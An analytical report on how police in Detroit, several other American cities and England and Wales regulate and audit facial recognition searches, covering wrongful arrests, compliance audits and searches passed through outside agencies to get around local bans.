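The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for the last full week of December lists nine searches, three each in murder, robbery and assault cases. One search produced a lead. The department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for early April records one search so far that year, in a murder case, which also produced a lead.

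The first policy evidently did not reduce use, which rose between 2020 and 2021. Much of the later fall in searches came before the settlement. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2024) for late February records six searches in the first eight weeks of that year, or about 39 a year, compared with 100 in 2023. Six is a small number to project from, but the timing fits the publicity about Woodruff and the rule changes that followed better than the court order.

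The crimes that justify a search are essentially the same as in 2019, so a loss of permission does not explain the decrease in searches. But a match is now less useful to detectives. In Woodruff's case, police went from a search to a warrant request in two days, and the new rules no longer let them proceed that way. The rules also added forms and approvals, and the penalty for a violation is dismissal. The department told BridgeDetroit that the new rules led to the decrease, but the number of searches can't show whether detectives are avoiding the risk of a wrong arrest or just the paperwork.

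Stricter screening is another possible cause. The weekly reports count only the requests that the department's intelligence unit fulfilled, so they don't show how many it turned down. The unit may have applied the policy and rejected, say, fifty requests in 2025 because the images were poor, or it may have received only nine because detectives had largely stopped asking.

Police may also have turned to other tools. The Michigan State Police run searches for local forces, and Detroit has an agreement to use that service. Detroit police say they include those searches in their reports to the board. BridgeDetroit requested the state's records to check this. It was quoted $1,000, narrowed its request and was still waiting when it published in April 2026. Detroit also had 566 licence plate readers in use by April 2025, plus 55 on vehicles, according to Ziyad (2025), in *Board of Police Commissioners*.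 These can supply leads in some of the same cases, but nobody has shown that detectives use them in place of face searches.

The crime categories allow a rough check on whether police kept to the purpose limit. Of the 115 requests in 2020, BridgeDetroit lists 107 for assault, robbery or murder. The other eight covered six categories, four of which (arson, kidnapping, threats against police and damage to property) are not on the present directive's list of permitted crimes. If the 2019 policy had the same list, between four and six requests, or about 3% to 5%, were outside the limit. This assumes that each record lists the most serious crime in the case. All nine searches in 2025 were for permitted crimes, but that is too few to show an improvement, because even at the 2020 rate, nine searches would include no violations about two times in three.

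The department reported no searches in violation of policy in 2025 or in early 2026. These are its own counts, and they cover only searches, so they would not include a detective who held a forbidden lineup after a proper search. The department also told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest. Without that number, no one can measure the rate of compliance with the corroboration rule.

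Even so, fewer searches reduce the danger to innocent people, whether or not compliance has improved. About 60% of the requests in 2020 produced a possible match, so investigators received roughly 69 leads that year, compared with one in 2025.

### The unpublished audit

The settlement required the department's Civil Rights Division to audit every case in which a facial recognition lead preceded an arrest or an arrest warrant. The audit was to start from a log of searches beginning on 22 February 2017 and cover arrests and warrants up to 10 August 2023. For each case, the auditors had to determine whether police had held a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If the only evidence was the match and any lineup, the department had to tell the prosecutor.

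This audit could show how often Detroit police corroborated a match before arresting someone, which the usage figures cannot. It was due in late December 2024, 180 days after the agreement. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in April 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary. There appears to be no public copy, and the agreement does not require one.

The department says it has no data on arrests, which is difficult to reconcile with a completed audit. The auditors had to identify the arrests that followed leads over more than six years. Either a list of those arrests exists, at least for the period up to August 2023, or the audit did not do what the agreement specified.

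### Enforcement until June 2028

If the city breaks the agreement, Williams can file a motion in the federal court, which may order compliance and award legal costs. That is a stronger remedy than New York's inspector has, but it depends on someone discovering the breach. The agreement appoints no independent monitor, and only its parties can bring the motion. A person whom Detroit police wrongly arrest in 2027 would have to file a separate lawsuit, as Woodruff did, or persuade Williams and his lawyers to act. The evidence may also be gone by then, because the directive requires police to keep their search logs for only one year.

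The court's jurisdiction ends on 28 June 2028, four years after the order. The city's promises to maintain the training programme and not to weaken the rules expire at the same time. Until then, the city must send the ACLU of Michigan any change it proposes to either directive.

The directives do not expire in 2028. The police will still need the board's approval to change them, but they will then be free to ask the board to allow lineups based on a match alone. The agreement sets no end date for the city's duty to implement and enforce the current facial recognition directive. After June 2028, though, Williams could no longer rely on this court's retained power to enforce the agreement and would probably have to start a new case.

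## Arrest records from 23 American departments, and an audit in Los Angeles

Detroit police have not published their count of how often they corroborated a match before an arrest. Washington Post reporters examined other departments' arrest records and reported in January 2025 that 15 of the 23 departments they could assess had arrested people without independent evidence. Two years earlier, an inspector general in Los Angeles had found officers complying with their facial recognition policy in nearly every search he sampled. Both findings can be true, because the inspector could not test whether officers corroborated their matches, which is what the reporters examined.

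### What the reporters counted

Few American police departments keep track of how they use facial recognition, and most do not have to disclose that they use it at all. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 departments that used it, drawing on contracts, press coverage and public records requests. Forty of them shared records of cases in which a search had led to an arrest. In 17 of the 40, the records were not detailed enough to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

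The Post adds that "in most cases" this contradicted the department's own policy, which required officers to corroborate such leads. If "cases" means departments, at least eight of the 15 broke their own rule, and the others may not have had one.

The nearly two-thirds figure is a share of departments, so it is weak evidence of how often officers made arrests without corroboration. Suppose that one such arrest was enough to put a department among the 15. If each department had made 20 arrests after a match, and each arrest had a 5% chance of being uncorroborated, about 64% of departments would have at least one uncorroborated arrest. If each had made only two arrests, the chance would have to be about 41% to produce roughly the same share.

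The 23 departments are also not a random sample. Among the 40 that cooperated, the share that had made an uncorroborated arrest would be 38% if none of the 17 with thin records had done so, and 80% if all of them had. For all 75 departments, the possible range is 20% to 89%. A department with something to hide had a reason to withhold its files, which would make the true share higher than the reporters found. But the reporters could also have overcounted, because they saw only the evidence that officers had written down. An officer who found the stolen goods but left them out of the file would look like one who never searched for them. Some departments denied making arrests on a match alone, but declined to supply documents to support this.

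The result also depends on what counts as independent evidence. In several cases, officers had relied only on their own judgment that two photographs showed the same person, or on showing the suspect's picture to a witness. The reporters did not accept either as an independent link to the crime, though some officials would. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and the local prosecutor defended them by saying that officers must be free to use "common sense and available methods". Such arrests can still be of the right person. One of the four people pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the article appeared.

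### Checks that police skipped

The Post also examined the eight wrongful arrests then known to have followed a facial recognition search in the United States. Police had no independent evidence connecting any of the eight people to the crimes. The reporters concluded that basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of them before they were arrested. When police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019, they already had DNA and fingerprints from the scene that pointed to someone else.

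Jason Vernau's case is unusual because the software identified him correctly. Miami police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, but the bank's investigator sent them footage of the wrong customer, Vernau, who had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. He spent three days in custody in July 2024. According to his lawyer, police never checked his bank accounts or the time of the transaction. A second examiner comparing the faces would have correctly approved the match, so only evidence about the crime itself could have exposed the mistake.

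By July 2026, the number of known wrongful arrests had risen to fifteen, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in one of the Florida cases described below. In more than half of those fifteen arrests, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs.

### Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis. He was left with a brain injury and almost no memory of the attack. The lead detective, Matthew Shute of the county's transit police, had only blurry footage, and a hood and surgical mask hid much of one attacker's face. Shute used facial recognition software to compare a still from the footage with more than 250,000 booking photographs, although the software's manual calls for a high-quality image. The software returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old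 father of four with no apparent connection to the crime scene.

In August 2021 officers showed Feldman six photographs. He told them he remembered very little. He set Gatlin's picture aside and pointed to another man. Matthew Welle, a city detective, did not accept the choice. When Feldman wavered, Welle encouraged him to imagine the two men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin, and Welle said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph.

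Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint, in which they wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified". He could not pay a $75,000 bond. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

The city's policy warns officers that results are "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". Showing a witness a man's photograph is a decision, and the match was the detectives' only basis for it, so they broke the policy if "any decision" is read literally. If the phrase covers only the decision to arrest, they could cite Feldman's identification as a second basis. It is also unclear whether the city's policy applied to Shute, who worked for the county.

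The lineup was easier to judge because accepted practice consists of definite steps, such as having it run by an officer who does not know which person is the suspect. The detectives had brought a third officer along to do this, but Welle interfered anyway. Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, obtained body-camera footage of the session after an officer mentioned it in a deposition. Judge Brian May watched it at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately barred the identification from court. Shute conceded at the same hearing that a poor image, a search and an improper lineup were not a reliable way to identify anyone. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month, and Gatlin sued in January 2025.

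St. Louis County police told the Post that they train officers to develop independent evidence and require a supervisor to review cases in which facial recognition contributes to an arrest. They would not discuss this case.

### Three arrests in Jacksonville

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office (JSO) in Florida runs facial recognition searches for its own cases and for smaller forces nearby. One of those forces, the Jacksonville Beach Police Department, was looking for a man who had tried in November 2023 to get a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's with him. An officer had used his phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The lawyers who wrote the complaint believe that a JSO sergeant, James Walters, ran a search with those photographs. Walters told the investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the photographs had produced "a 93% match on facial features"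 to Robert Dillon.

The 93% figure is a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the suspect. He lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and the restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer.

According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), O'Connell then telephoned Dillon, who denied everything, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell had an analyst check licence plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles, and neither had appeared anywhere in the county on the three days around the incident. Another officer showed six photographs to the manager, but nobody showed them to the girl. The manager, who had seen the suspect two months earlier, said she was "100%" sure it was Dillon.

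O'Connell then left the case alone for six months. In July 2024 he applied for a warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice but leaving out the licence plate results, Dillon's denial and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed it, and Dillon spent a night in jail that August. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October. This account is what Dillon's lawyers allege, although it draws heavily on police notes and the warrant. According to the police report cited in *AI, Wrong Guy*, by the local television station Action News Jax, two witnesses picked Dillon, but his lawyers name only one.

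O'Connell did look for further evidence, and most of what he found pointed away from Dillon. A rule that requires corroboration doesn't address such evidence unless it also requires officers to disclose it. Under Detroit's rule that investigators must attach the examiner's report to a warrant request, the judge would have seen how poor the image was, but not that the licence plate search had found nothing.

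Each agency could also assign responsibility to another. Sheriff T.K. Waters told Action News Jax that he would "probably kick" an officer out of his office for offering a facial recognition hit as probable cause. He added that he could not speak for the Jacksonville Beach investigation. Jacksonville Beach police replied that the decision to go ahead with a warrant was "solely" up to prosecutors.

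The second man, Jalil Richardson, was a suspect in the sheriff's own investigation. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car that turned out to be stolen. A JSO officer searched with surveillance footage of the sale and got what the office called an 85% match to Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police arrested him in March 2026. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina during the sale.

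The ACLU alleges that after the search, officers' only further step was to show the buyer a photo lineup. The office's statement, printed in Action News Jax's *JSO*, adds that the buyer's brother, who was also at the sale, picked Richardson from a separate lineup. One judge signed the warrant, and a second found probable cause after a hearing at which Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again. The statement also mentions "other evidence" without describing it.

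Two identifications by people who had met the seller are weaker evidence than they seem, because the lookalike problem affects both. Under the assumptions of the Detroit calculation, two witnesses picking the suspect raises the chance that the lead is right from 25% to 98% if the suspect is an ordinary one, but only to 75% if the suspect is a lookalike. Even 75% is probably too high, because the calculation treats the witnesses' mistakes as independent, and a face close enough to fool one brother may well fool the other.

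Sheriff Waters's standard did not protect Richardson, because the sheriff's officers had evidence besides the hit. A phone call to Richardson's employer might have protected him.

In September 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported another wrongful arrest by the sheriff's officers. The arrest cost a 38-year-old man, called Nick in the article, $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. The deputy responsible had been working on a child-sex sting. A month later she was still not on a list of unreliable officers, according to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026). Jacksonville Beach police promoted O'Connell to corporal less than six weeks after prosecutors dropped the case against Dillon.

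### Corroboration without a definition

The Jacksonville Beach policy, which took effect in April 2022, requires officers to base any action on "the agency's own identity determination and not solely" on the search results, which are "strictly investigative leads". It sets no standard for how officers make that determination. Clare Garvie found the same gap across American policies in her 2022 study.

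This gap makes it hard to prove a breach. To show that O'Connell disobeyed the policy, an investigator would have to establish that a lineup built around the match is not an "identity determination", and the text does not settle that. Even Dillon's own lawyers, at the ACLU of Florida, argue that an officer could reasonably read the policy as permitting what O'Connell did. That reading is plausible, though the lawyers have a reason to argue for it, since federal civil rights law makes a city liable for its own policies and practices but not simply for employing an officer who broke them.

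The policy refers only to FACESNXT, the Florida face database run by the Pinellas County sheriff. Dillon's lawyers first alleged that Walters had used that database, but in the amended complaint they wrote only of "an FRT database" (FRT stands for facial recognition technology). If he used a different one, the department may have had no written rule for the result.

Since 2023, Florida has required departments with access to the Pinellas database to publish a policy. The ACLU of Florida says the state set no standards for what the policy must contain, so a department can meet the requirement with a policy like Jacksonville Beach's.

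The same conduct can breach one rule but not another, depending on their wording. The table applies four rules to an arrest in which police had only a match followed by a lineup identification. The Los Angeles rule, Special Order No. 2-2021, lists witness lineups as an example of further investigation.

| Rule | What it requires | Do a match and a lineup satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | The match must not be the sole basis for "any decision" | Depends on what counts as a decision |
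| Jacksonville Beach, 2022 | The agency's "own identity determination" | Arguably yes |
| Los Angeles, 2021 | "Further investigation" beyond the match | Apparently yes |
| Detroit, 2024 | Independent evidence in addition to any lineup | No |

Under any of the first three rules, a department could issue the same denial as New York's police and still make arrests like Gatlin's.

### The Los Angeles audit

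Los Angeles police had used the county's face search under the county's rules since 2009, and adopted their own order in January 2021. The order limits searches to criminal investigations, imminent threats to life and people who cannot identify themselves. Officers may use only the county system, which held about nine million booking photographs, and must complete a day's training first. They must compare the results themselves and record every search on a form. They may not search with artists' sketches or with images from body cameras, car cameras or any other camera an employee carries, including a phone. As worded, the order would have barred searches using the photographs of the McDonald's screen.

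The civilian board that oversees the department asked its inspector general to check compliance, and he reported the results in *Review of the Department's Use of Photo Comparison Technology* (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, 2022). He drew 77 searches at random from a list of all 380 made on the county system in the second quarter of 2021. He added all six searches that officers had made of other California counties' collections, for a total of 83 searches by 39 people. The list did not depend on officers' own forms, so the sample could include searches that nobody had written up.

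He applied nine tests. All 39 people had taken the training, and all were working on criminal investigations. Officers had completed a form for 77 of the 83 searches, or 93%. Five of the six missing forms belonged to one employee who was on injury leave and filled them in after returning. The other six tests checked the 77 completed forms for details such as the purpose of the search, a case number and the date, and all 77 included them.

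A smaller check of 25 searches from the last quarter of 2021 found no failures. With a sample that small, forms could still be missing for as many as 11% of searches, at the 95% confidence level.

The department's own inspectors had examined all 380 searches from the second quarter and found 30 without a form, a compliance rate of 92%. Two employees temporarily lost their access as a result. The inspectors also found that the case-tracking software kept only one form per case, so a second search overwrote the record of the first. The department later fixed this.

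These are good results for record keeping, and the inspector concluded that staff were complying with the order. But seven of his nine tests concerned the form, and none covered the requirement to compare the faces by eye. He also reported that he could not tell whether officers had used forbidden pictures, because the form did not record where an image came from. The form had only tick boxes for the outcome, such as "Assisted in suspect identification", which officers ticked in 391 cases in 2021. He could not determine how many of those cases led to an arrest, or what evidence officers had gathered beforehand.

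He also found no procedure for tracking stops, detentions or arrests that followed a false match. If Los Angeles police had arrested someone like Dillon in 2021, the forms would have shown a properly recorded search.

### Eighteen searches on Clearview

In November 2020, two months before the order, the department learned that some employees were using Clearview AI, the service used for the Ahmed search in New York. They had received free trials after attending a training course on criminal investigation. An internal inquiry found 15 employees with accounts. Eight had run 18 searches in total for police work, and the other seven did not know they had accounts.

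On the day the department found out, it sent all staff a notice that outside facial recognition software was prohibited, and it blocked the Clearview website on its computers. The 18 searches predated the 2021 order and so did not breach it, but they show a gap in the later compliance figures. The inspector drew his sample from searches on the county system and on those of other counties with the same vendor, so a Clearview search on an officer's personal phone in 2021 would not have appeared in those records. The inspector recommended that investigators sign a statement that they knew which system was authorised, and that the department block other outside facial recognition websites too.

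### Why the two results differ

The findings differ mainly because the inspector and the reporters tested different rules. The inspector checked whether officers had the right training and recorded their searches, which they nearly always did, while the reporters checked whether police had independent evidence before an arrest. A detective can complete the Los Angeles form in full and still arrest someone based only on a match and a lineup.

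Recording a search is also easier than looking for independent evidence. It takes a few minutes, and an officer who skips it can lose access to the system. Looking for evidence may take weeks, and a detective who finds none may have to give up the only suspect. High compliance with the recording rule is therefore weak evidence of compliance with the rule on independent evidence, even in the same department.

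Neither the inspector nor the reporters could have done the other's work with the records they had. Los Angeles had a nearly complete list of searches, from which the inspector could calculate a rate, but the forms contained almost nothing about arrests. The reporters had files about arrests, but no complete list of searches or of the arrests that followed them. Judged by its forms alone, Los Angeles would have been among the 17 departments whose records had too little detail to assess. The case files might have contained more, although only four of the 25 later searches appeared in the case notes.

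Differences in method also explain some of the gap. The inspector took a random sample and reported the share of searches that passed, so one bad search among 83 would have lowered his figure by about one percentage point. The reporters classified each department by whether it had made uncorroborated arrests. They also used a stricter standard of evidence than the one in the Los Angeles order. An inspector applying that order to Gatlin's arrest could have counted the lineup as further investigation, whereas the reporters saw no independent evidence.

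Los Angeles officers may also have been more careful. The county's training, which the inspector attended, repeatedly stressed that a match needs substantial follow-up. To check whether officers were more careful, an auditor would have to find which of the 391 cases where a search helped identify a suspect ended in an arrest, and what evidence the detective had by the time of the arrest. The inspector recommended that officers record the specific evidence that corroborated each match. The revised form reproduced in his report has a blank line for comments, but no entry for corroboration.

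## New Orleans, San Francisco and Austin: restricted searches run by someone else

Like the New York detective in the Ahmed case, police in other cities have had outsiders run searches that local rules restricted. New Orleans police received live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network for about two years, although a city ordinance allowed only searches of still pictures through a state office. Officers in San Francisco and Austin, which had banned the technology, asked agencies that still had it to run searches.

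### The route New Orleans required

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020. Before the ban, its officers got searches through "state and federal partners", according to the ACLU of Louisiana. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that in July 2022, as killings rose, the council partly reversed the ban and listed 39 crimes that police could investigate with the technology.

Two weeks later the council added safeguards. An early draft required a judge to approve each search, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, and the council dropped the requirement. It kept a rule that the police must report every quarter how often they requested searches and whether arrests followed.

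The New Orleans police had no facial recognition software of their own, so they sent permitted searches to the Louisiana Fusion Center, where state police and other agencies share information. The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022) required a detective to swear on a form that all other reasonable ways of identifying the person had failed, except in an emergency. A supervisor and the department's Intelligence Unit then reviewed the request. At the fusion centre, two trained examiners had to agree on a match before returning it, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). The policy also banned using facial recognition "as a surveillance tool" and required audits of searches.

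New Orleans police used this route for facial recognition 13 times in its first nine months. They got five possible identities, two of them bad matches, and made no arrests, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). By May 2025 the searches had helped with one arrest. Investigators complained that the process took too long.

### Alerts from a private network

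Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA in 2009. It has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other property, and about 200 of them can recognise faces. These compare passers-by with a watchlist that Lagarde compiles, partly from booking photographs. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers who had installed it on their phones. The Post dates the first face-recognition cameras to early 2023, but Lagarde said 2022 in NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

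The alerts bypassed nearly every step of the official route, including a supervisor's approval of the search and the requirement that two examiners agree on the match. An officer who received an alert quickly looked up the person and went to make the arrest. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, although the ordinance limited the technology to investigations of violent crime.

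In 2024 a detective looking for someone who had snatched a phone sent Lagarde stills from a city camera. Lagarde searched older footage for the same clothing, found a clearer picture of the man's face and used facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective then found social media photographs of a man with matching tattoos, which provided evidence beyond the face, and obtained a warrant. Lagarde added the man to the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted police. He later pleaded guilty to theft. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not his use of facial recognition.

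Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that its facial recognition cameras had played a role in at least 34 arrests. None of the arrests that the Post identified appeared in the department's reports to the council. If Project NOLA's count is right, the council heard of one arrest out of 35. The count may be too high or too low. David Barnes, a police sergeant, said Lagarde sometimes overstates what his technology contributed, while Lagarde says he posts only a small fraction of his successful matches. Without a list of cases, nobody can tell how many people the cameras misidentified.

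### The pause and what continued

On 8 April 2025 the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Project NOLA to turn off the alerts until she was sure they complied with the law. A captain had raised the problem during a review, and the Post had been requesting records about the alerts since February. Kirkpatrick ordered a further review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed, how often the matches were wrong and whether officers had broken the ordinance.

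The city's civilian watchdog, the Office of the Independent Police Monitor, also planned a formal document covering how police compliance had been assessed, according to its *June 2025 OIPM Monthly Report* (2025). Neither Kirkpatrick's findings nor the watchdog's document appears to be public.

The pause stopped the automatic alerts to police, but Project NOLA's staff still received them and passed on locations by phone, text and email. In December 2025 Lagarde told NPR that he was still sending police "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they were looking for. State police and federal agencies also kept receiving matches. Kirkpatrick called this a "double standard", according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*.

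*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails that Matthew Wollenweber, a local privacy researcher, obtained through records requests. The emails show that in November 2025, seven months into the pause, city officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects to locate. He told one detective that he had "reactivated your account". Stanley, who works for the ACLU, infers that the practice continued into 2026, but Wollenweber has received no records from after November.

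Two council members had proposed an ordinance to legalise live facial recognition. It would have required outside operators such as Project NOLA to report their scans, watchlists, matches, resulting arrests and accuracy every quarter, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. One sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, saying through a spokesperson that it needed further study, Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported. So the 2022 restrictions stayed in place without the new reporting duty.

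The New Orleans Police Department has also drafted a revision of its own policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*. The draft would let officers use facial recognition to locate people in several situations, including when there is a warrant for their arrest, and it omits the ban on using the technology as a surveillance tool. In other respects it is stricter than the 2022 policy. Like Detroit's rules, it forbids an arrest based only on a match and a lineup identification. It does not appear to have taken effect.

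### Banned searches in San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco's ban took effect in 2019. MacMillan (2024), a Washington Post reporter, found that the city's police had since asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which returned a match. Two officers made the requests in 2020 and 2021 while looking for suspects in robberies, stabbings and an assault. Both asked a fusion centre, and one also asked police in neighbouring Daly City.

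The department disclosed the five requests in a report to the city's board of supervisors. A spokesman said the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. Internal investigators examined all five, but the spokesman would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone. The city imposed no consequences on the department.

Austin's ban, passed in June 2020, bars city employees from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approves an exception for an imminent threat. Police in Leander, a suburb with access to Clearview AI, gave Austin officers the results of at least 13 searches. Austin officers had explicitly asked for six of them between May 2022 and January 2024, but it isn't clear whether they had asked for the other seven.

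One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and he became known among Austin police. A detective wrote to him that the Robbery Unit had recommended him. Austin police said that neither the department nor city officials had authorised the searches, and opened an investigation. As the ban is worded, an officer who used any of the 13 results broke it unless an exception applied, whether or not he had asked for the search.

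Clearview's terms forbade customers to share access with anyone outside their agency, but its software made results easy to export. In 2023 the company told customers it would restrict exports, partly because untrained recipients might make mistakes. The Leander officer appears to have kept sharing results by pasting images into emails.

Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh council member, foresaw this problem in 2020, when he called his city's proposed ban "window dressing" because its police could get searches through the state.

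A ban also leaves the results of earlier searches in case files. Milwaukee's police department has banned facial recognition, but *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that cases in which its officers had used it were still in the criminal justice system in September 2026. Some defence lawyers and civil rights advocates there say these cases still raise questions about accuracy and disclosure. MacMillan found that investigators elsewhere rarely mention the technology in police reports, and that prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it.

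### When an outsider's search counts as use

The San Francisco requests clearly broke the rules, as the department conceded. A case is harder to judge when the rule does not mention outsiders, as with the New York fire marshal's search, or when an outsider sends a result that nobody requested.

New Orleans police have treated requests to Project NOLA as falling outside their rules. Wollenweber filed complaints against the officers who had sent photographs to Lagarde. According to Stanley, the department dismissed the complaints because it did not consider a request a "use" of facial recognition. But the department's 2022 policy requires all requests for "use of or access to" the software to go through the Intelligence Unit. An officer who sent a photograph straight to Lagarde for a face search broke that rule, even if only Lagarde used the software.

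Another rule in the same policy does have a gap. It bars officers from making direct requests to "another jurisdiction, the State, or any federal agency" without approval from the Intelligence Unit's supervisor, but it doesn't cover requests to Project NOLA, which is a private nonprofit.

Jason Williams, the New Orleans district attorney, defended the use of unrequested information by comparing a call from Lagarde to one from "Miss Johnson looking out of her window" and reporting a crime. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local group, argued that the ordinance lets police use results they did not request from a system they do not control. "So, technically, no law was broken," he said in the commission's *Face Value*.

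Goyeneche's argument may cover an unsolicited tip, but not the detective in the phone case, who went to Lagarde for help, or the officers who sent photographs in November 2025. It also fits the app alerts poorly, because officers had to install the app to receive them. Signing up once to be told of every future match is much closer to making a request than to answering a neighbour's call.

In 2020 San Francisco police charged a man with a gun offence after a facial recognition search by Northern California's regional intelligence centre identified him. The police said they had not requested the search and had identified him by other means. Mike Sena, the centre's director, said his analysts always pass on such leads and would not "just sit on" the name of a murder suspect. Chesa Boudin, then the city's district attorney, said police could get searches without asking by circulating pictures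 of suspects to agencies likely to run them. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

Kirkpatrick also defends the technology, which she said helped police identify one of ten inmates who escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, a month after she paused the alerts. But she wants the city to run its own system, because "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government one, since the people who host his cameras can unplug them. That gives no control to the passers-by whose faces the cameras scan. The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, says a private operator does not have to share information about its matches, even when a defendant needs it.

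### Could anyone audit a rule on receiving results?

Austin's ban on using outside results is difficult to audit, because the outsider who runs a search also keeps the log.

Searches run on another agency's behalf are easier to audit when the police hold the log, as they did in San Francisco. In May 2026, staff there reviewed searches of the department's own licence plate database and found 299 over about a year that Sena's intelligence centre had run for federal or out-of-state agencies, according to *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026). The police then cut off access. To check Austin's face searches in the same way, an auditor would need Leander's records, and those records would have to show which searches were for Austin. A rule in the 2022 New Orleans policy would help, because it requires anyone who runs a search for someone else to name the person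 who asked.

Requests to Project NOLA may be easy to check if Lagarde cooperates. He says he obtains a case number for every facial recognition request from police. The department could compare his list with the requests its Intelligence Unit approved, and a case number without an approved request would probably mean a breach. He also says he plans to publish how many requests he gets and from which agencies, but those totals would not be enough for this comparison.

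An auditor could also search officers' messages. MacMillan found the Austin searches largely through emails, and Wollenweber found the New Orleans requests the same way. This would miss phone calls and probably most texts on personal phones. The police may also have no records at all. When Wollenweber asked the New Orleans police about particular Project NOLA alerts and identifications, they repeatedly replied that they had no records, he wrote in The Lens' *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras*.

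Unrequested tips are the hardest to audit, because they may involve neither a case number nor an email from the officer. The draft New Orleans policy would require officers to log requests and uses that involve "any outside entity", but an officer who doesn't regard acting on a tip as a use would log nothing. Requiring officers to record every outside result they receive would avoid disputes over what counts as a use, and police could still follow up a murder lead. An auditor could check compliance by taking a random sample of arrests and asking how police had learned each person's name or location. In the phone case, Lagarde's name in the police report would have been enough reason to ask whether he had used facial recognition.

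Such an audit would also need access to police files. Federal court oversight of the New Orleans police, which produced the 2023 audit recording investigators' complaints about delays, ended in November 2025. The local watchdog, the Office of the Independent Police Monitor, remains, but it depends on the police for data and has limited power to verify it, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

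## England and Wales: force policies, national inspections and a planned statute

Each of the 43 police forces in England and Wales writes its own rules for facial recognition, but national bodies inspect how the forces use it. In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's written policy on live facial recognition was lawful. Seven months later, inspectors looking at retrospective searches reported that some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence. A week before that report, the government had announced that it would put the rules into a statute and create an independent watchdog.

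### Who writes the rules

Parliament has not passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. The inspectors' report found "no comprehensive statutory framework governing this technology's use", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. Forces rely on their general powers and must comply with human rights, equality and data protection law. The College of Policing, the professional body for police, publishes national guidance on live facial recognition. Each force decides in its own policy who may go on a watchlist, who may authorise a deployment and who may run a search.

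The Data Protection Act 2018 also requires forces to assess the risks in writing whenever their handling of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, as the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, notes in its assessment for retrospective searches. The force writes the assessment itself, so it makes the first judgment on whether its safeguards are good enough.

All forces run retrospective searches, but only 13 used live facial recognition as of March 2026, according to POST. Some use a third kind, operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone app that compares the face with a preset watchlist.

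### What was wrong in Bridges

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought the first major legal challenge to live facial recognition in Britain. South Wales Police had used it near him twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

The appeal judges found that the force's documents gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The watchlist categories included people wanted on warrants, but also anyone about whom the police needed intelligence, which could mean almost anybody. The documents set no criteria for where the cameras could go. The court therefore held that the interference with Bridges's privacy did not meet the European Convention on Human Rights' requirement that it be "in accordance with the law".

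Such a loose rule is also useless to an auditor, because every watchlist complies if officers may add anyone of interest.

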